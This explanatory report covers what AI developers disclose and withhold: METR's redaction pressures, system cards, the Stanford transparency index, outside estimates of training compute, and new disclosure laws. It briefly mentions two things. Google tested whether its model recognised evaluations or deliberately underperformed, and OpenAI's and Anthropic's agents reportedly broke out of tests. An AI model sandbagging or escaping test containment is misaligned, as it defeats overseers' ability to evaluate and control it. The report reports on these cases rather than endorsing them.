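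Companies' power to revoke access remains a problem, as METR's own account of its four-company exercise shows. METR wrote that its need for good relations with companies led it to offer them the silent exit and to set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In its work at OpenAI, METR worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and said this had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

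METR stands by its conclusions and is open about the pressure it faces, so readers can allow for it. The pressure probably makes its reports err in the company's favour, so a criticism that survives the process deserves more weight than a reassurance. METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices when METR wrote that the company had understated its acceleration.

A better contract could fix the length of access in advance, so that a company could not cut it short after an awkward question. It could also require the evaluator to announce when a participant withdraws, and let a third party with no stake in the result settle disputes over redactions. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

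## What AI developers publish about their models and what they withhold

METR's researchers spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Analysts without that access have to work from what developers publish and estimate the rest.

### What analysts need and where they look

Forecasters want to know how much computing power goes into each new model, because developers have improved their models largely by using more of it. No single document covers both this and what other analysts want to know.

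| What analysts want to know | Why | Where a developer may publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model | To forecast progress and tell which laws apply | Technical papers, rarely. Securities filings may give spending. |
| Training data | To look for copyrighted work, private information and leaked test questions | Short summaries |
| Internal use | To judge whether AI is speeding up AI research | Risk reports |
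| Test results | To compare models' abilities and safeguards | System cards |
| Incidents | To learn what goes wrong in practice | Company posts, or reports that only regulators see |

Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model. A risk report covers the dangers from all of a company's models together, including those that only its staff use. Companies use a safety framework to set out in advance which model abilities would require them to add safeguards.

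Companies have reason to be careful in securities filings because investors can sue over false statements. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they prepared to sell shares. Epoch AI compared their figures with estimates for OpenAI and found that the final training run took only a small share of research computing at all three. In its amended S-1 of November 2026, the filing that precedes a sale of shares in the United States, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

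### What Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon contains

In July 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish a report on every major public release more powerful than existing models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, as Fortune (2025) pointed out at the time. The report came weeks later, and an AI governance expert called it "meager", according to Kahn and Nolan in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

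Google did better with a later model, Gemini 4 Argon. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced it on 30 September 2026 in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google released its safety report on 13 October, the day Kavukcuoglu opened the model to the public. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, and its contents list gives an idea of what a current system card covers.

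| | Argon report |
|---|---|
| Stated | Google's assessment of the model against its danger thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control |
| Summarised | Outside testing, in about a page for each kind of misuse. The finding that AI had not significantly sped up Google's research, in about two pages. |
| Missing | Any heading in the first 90 pages on the amount of training compute, the sources of training data or what customers use the model for |

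AI developers publish some information that no customer could produce. Google, for example, discusses whether its model recognised that it was being tested on weapons questions or deliberately underperformed. But it devotes eleven pages to its own assessment of manipulation and only about one to outside testing of the same risk, which leaves readers who doubt Google's assessment with little other evidence.

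System cards can also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, so readers have to check which one each result belongs to. Anthropic mislabelled figures in three sections of its June card for the previous pair, and corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" two days after publication.

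In the same update, Anthropic rewrote its account of the hidden limits on Fable 5 that had angered researchers. It also removed a footnote on how models behaved under the earlier limits, according to the changelog in the revised card. The changelog is good practice because readers at least learn that the text has changed. But it only describes the deleted footnote, so anyone who wants the original wording needs a copy of the first version.

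### Is disclosure getting better or worse?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the main attempt to measure disclosure across companies. It gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. One indicator is whether the company discloses the computing power used in the final training run. Companies can respond to their scores before publication.

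The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), found that the average score had fallen almost to its level in the first edition.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies sent reports, often with new information |
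| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies sent reports, and researchers compiled six |

The editions are not strictly comparable. Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method, because companies used their reports to disclose facts they had never published, on about 17 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers replaced many indicators and made several harder to satisfy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to send a report, down from 74 per cent the year before. Anthropic was among the companies that sent a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

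The average also depends on which companies were scored. Four newcomers had low scores in 2025: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them the average would have been about 49, a fall of nine points instead of 17. That comparison is still imperfect because five of the companies scored in 2024 had dropped out.

Some of the decline is certainly real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that training its model took 6 × 10²³ calculations, but gave no figure in 2025. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven scored lower in the second year. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google six and Anthropic five. Harder indicators could easily explain the small losses but probably not the large ones.

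Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how much its models' training data overlapped with the tests used to score them, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and other models that companies have since replaced, so the 2025 index can't show whether fuller safety reports like Argon's have raised scores in 2026. Even a long report on dangerous abilities would earn only a few points, because the index gives equal weight to topics such as energy use and the treatment of data workers.

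### How outsiders estimate training compute

Leading developers used to publish how much computation they used to train their models. OpenAI reported 3.14 × 10²³ calculations for GPT-3 in 2020, but left the number out of its 2023 report on GPT-4. Meta still published a figure in 2024, reporting 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

Epoch AI keeps the best-known public record of training compute. Its *Data on AI Models* explains that coverage depends on what companies and others make public. Many of the compute figures are estimates, so the data includes a column for the method behind each one, as the copy on DataHub shows. Counting the models that have a figure would therefore overstate how many developers published one.

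An estimate often starts with a data centre. Epoch AI works out the centre's power supply from the cooling units in satellite images. Free Sentinel-2 images are too blurred for counting equipment but can show when construction started. Air-quality permits typically list the backup generators, whose capacity gives a second estimate of the power supply. A company can't easily withhold these permits, since it needs them before it can run the generators.

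Epoch AI still depends on image sellers such as Vantor and Airbus, and the 2026 imagery restrictions covered the Gulf states, where developers are building large data centres.

Suppose the images and permits suggest that a new data centre can supply 140 megawatts to its computers, and the company is known to have trained its latest model there. (The site is invented.)

1. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server around it. The building could therefore hold about 100,000 of them.
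2. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision usual in training, so together they can do 10²⁰.
3. The company trained the model for about 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. At full speed the chips would have done 7.8 × 10²⁶ calculations.
4. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If they reached 35 per cent of full speed, the total was 2.7 × 10²⁶.

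Each input is uncertain.

| Input | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 80,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Days | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Share of full speed | 25 per cent | 35 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Training compute | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |

The outer figures assume that all three guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and a fairer range is about 1.6 to 4.6 × 10²⁶. That is precise enough to establish that the model used several times more compute than Llama 3.1, but not whether the company used twice as much as a rival with an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶.

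Meta's figures can be used to check the method. Meta disclosed that its largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. If the chips ran at 35 per cent of full speed, they did 3.9 × 10²⁵ calculations, close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta published. The match is partly luck, because a guess of 25 or 50 per cent would have given 2.8 or 5.6 × 10²⁵. Closed developers don't publish chip-hours either.

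Assuming that a company used all its chips to train one model would be a serious mistake, because companies also use chips to answer customers' questions and run experiments. According to Epoch AI, experiments use chips less fully than a final training run does. Epoch AI also found that training time for leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, so the length of last year's run is a poor guide to this year's.

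Spending is easier to estimate than training compute. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI also calculates that Anthropic's computing bill is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. These figures indicate each company's overall capacity, but not how much it put into any one model.

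The computing power that Google's AI laboratories use is harder to estimate. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but they divide it among their AI laboratories, cloud customers and other services. In May 2026, Epoch AI considered it unclear whether the laboratories used even half of it.

### Two statements from Google DeepMind

In its October report on Argon, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It added that some parts of the research were becoming automated but humans remained involved. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), the main evidence was that Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate and that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational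 investment.

On 29 November Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in Google DeepMind's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited it with the faster pace of releases, but did not claim that the process runs on its own. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

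The two statements could both be true. Suppose researchers and extra chips alone raised Google's index by 14 points last year. This year the easy improvements have run out, so researchers and chips add only nine points, and help from AI adds five. Progress is no faster, but AI is a major factor in it. Google's safety thresholds allow for this because the company tracks automation and acceleration separately. Google said in its earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro that the two would probably appear together but that each could raise risks on its own.

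Alternatively, AI's contribution may have grown between the two statements. But six weeks is a short time for that, and Google was probably already working on the later models when it wrote the October report.

Incentives may also explain some of the difference. A finding of acceleration could bring Google closer to its own danger threshold, whereas the head of a laboratory benefits from giving a financial newspaper an impression of momentum. The October statement deserves more weight because Google defined what it was measuring and gave figures.

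A reporter could email Kavukcuoglu to ask whether he meant that progress was faster than before or only that AI had contributed to it, and which months he was describing. That would be the easiest of several ways an outsider could try to settle the matter, though Google need not answer.

Public test scores would be a more independent source, but they rise too slowly to reveal a short-term change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a laboratory would gain 1.4 points in the 36 days between the first and last Gemini 4 releases, or 2.8 points if progress had doubled in speed. That difference is too small to separate from the ordinary variation between models, so an analyst would need a year or more of scores to detect the doubling.

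Even then, the analyst would need to know how much computing power each model used, because Google says that extra computing power raised Argon's score. Without those figures, outsiders cannot separate the effect of more computing power from the effect of AI help. An evaluator inside the company, with dated index scores and records of computing power, could try, as METR did at Anthropic.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes how some observers take the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is on the way, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Published figures might not settle the disagreement, but they would give both sides the same evidence.

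### What the law requires

Until 2026, nearly all of this disclosure was voluntary. The main laws now require developers to disclose some information to the public and some only to officials or auditors.

| Law | Dates | For the public | For authorities or auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, and a report with each new frontier model | Incident reports within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use |
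| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Duties similar to those in New York and California | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU's AI Act | Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation on request, including training compute, and access to evaluate models |

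The duties in New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. SB 53 reserves its fullest duties for companies above the same revenue threshold, so a small company with a powerful model has to publish less.

SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, but it doesn't require them to publish how many they used. A monitor may therefore have to estimate the number to find out whether the law covers a company. In the example above, the lowest estimate was only just over 10²⁶.

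California also lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These descriptions resemble METR's table of the evidence it could not discuss, but California can punish a company that breaks the rule. Only the state's attorney general can bring such a case, so a researcher who suspects an unjustified redaction can complain but can't sue. Under the DSA, by contrast, researchers have taken X to court.

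Incident reports could be the most useful new source, but the public will see little of them. California exempts individual reports from its public records law and will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. Secrecy makes companies more willing to report failures fully, and some reports will describe weaknesses that attackers could use. But a summary that doesn't name the company won't much help a hospital choose between two models.

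Illinois has gone furthest towards checking what companies claim. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could ask for the figures behind a statement like Google's if the audit covers that part of the company's framework. Monitors will see only what the auditors or companies publish.

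The European Commission has the strongest powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that it can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its officials can therefore demand the number that Epoch AI has to estimate, but the AI Act doesn't require companies to tell the public. It is also unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out of tests, some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covered such testing, The Next Web reported in October. The Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters.

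### The case for withholding, and replies

OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape" and safety when it withheld GPT-4's training details in 2023. Competition is a real reason, because a rival that knew a model's size, data sources and training compute would know much of how to build it and could avoid expensive failures. IBM, with its score of 95, discloses nearly everything and stays in business, but it sells mainly to other businesses and isn't racing to build the strongest model, so it risks less by disclosing.

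The argument is weaker for a single total. Rivals probably have better estimates of one another's computing power than the public does, because they hire one another's staff and buy from the same suppliers. A company could also publish a range, such as 2 to 3 × 10²⁶, or wait a year before publishing the total. Either would help forecasters more than the outside estimate above, and competitors would learn very little from it about how to build the next model.

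Security justifies withholding some details from the public as much as from invited evaluators, but it doesn't explain why developers don't publish training compute or customer statistics.

A developer may also fear that publishing information will speed up its rivals. Anthropic gave this reason for the redactions in METR's study, and it is persuasive for details of method. The argument is harder to assess for a figure alone, such as the finding that progress had doubled in speed. The figure reveals no methods, but it could lead rivals to put more money into automated research and so intensify the race. However, governments and the public can't prepare for faster progress if only the companies know about it, and Anthropic did let METR publish that figure.

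Companies also withhold information because of legal risk, though they are less open about this reason. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. A detailed list of training sources could help other authors sue, which gives a company a strong motive to keep the list short. But this is a poor reason for the public to accept, since the list would matter most if the company had used work it had no right to.
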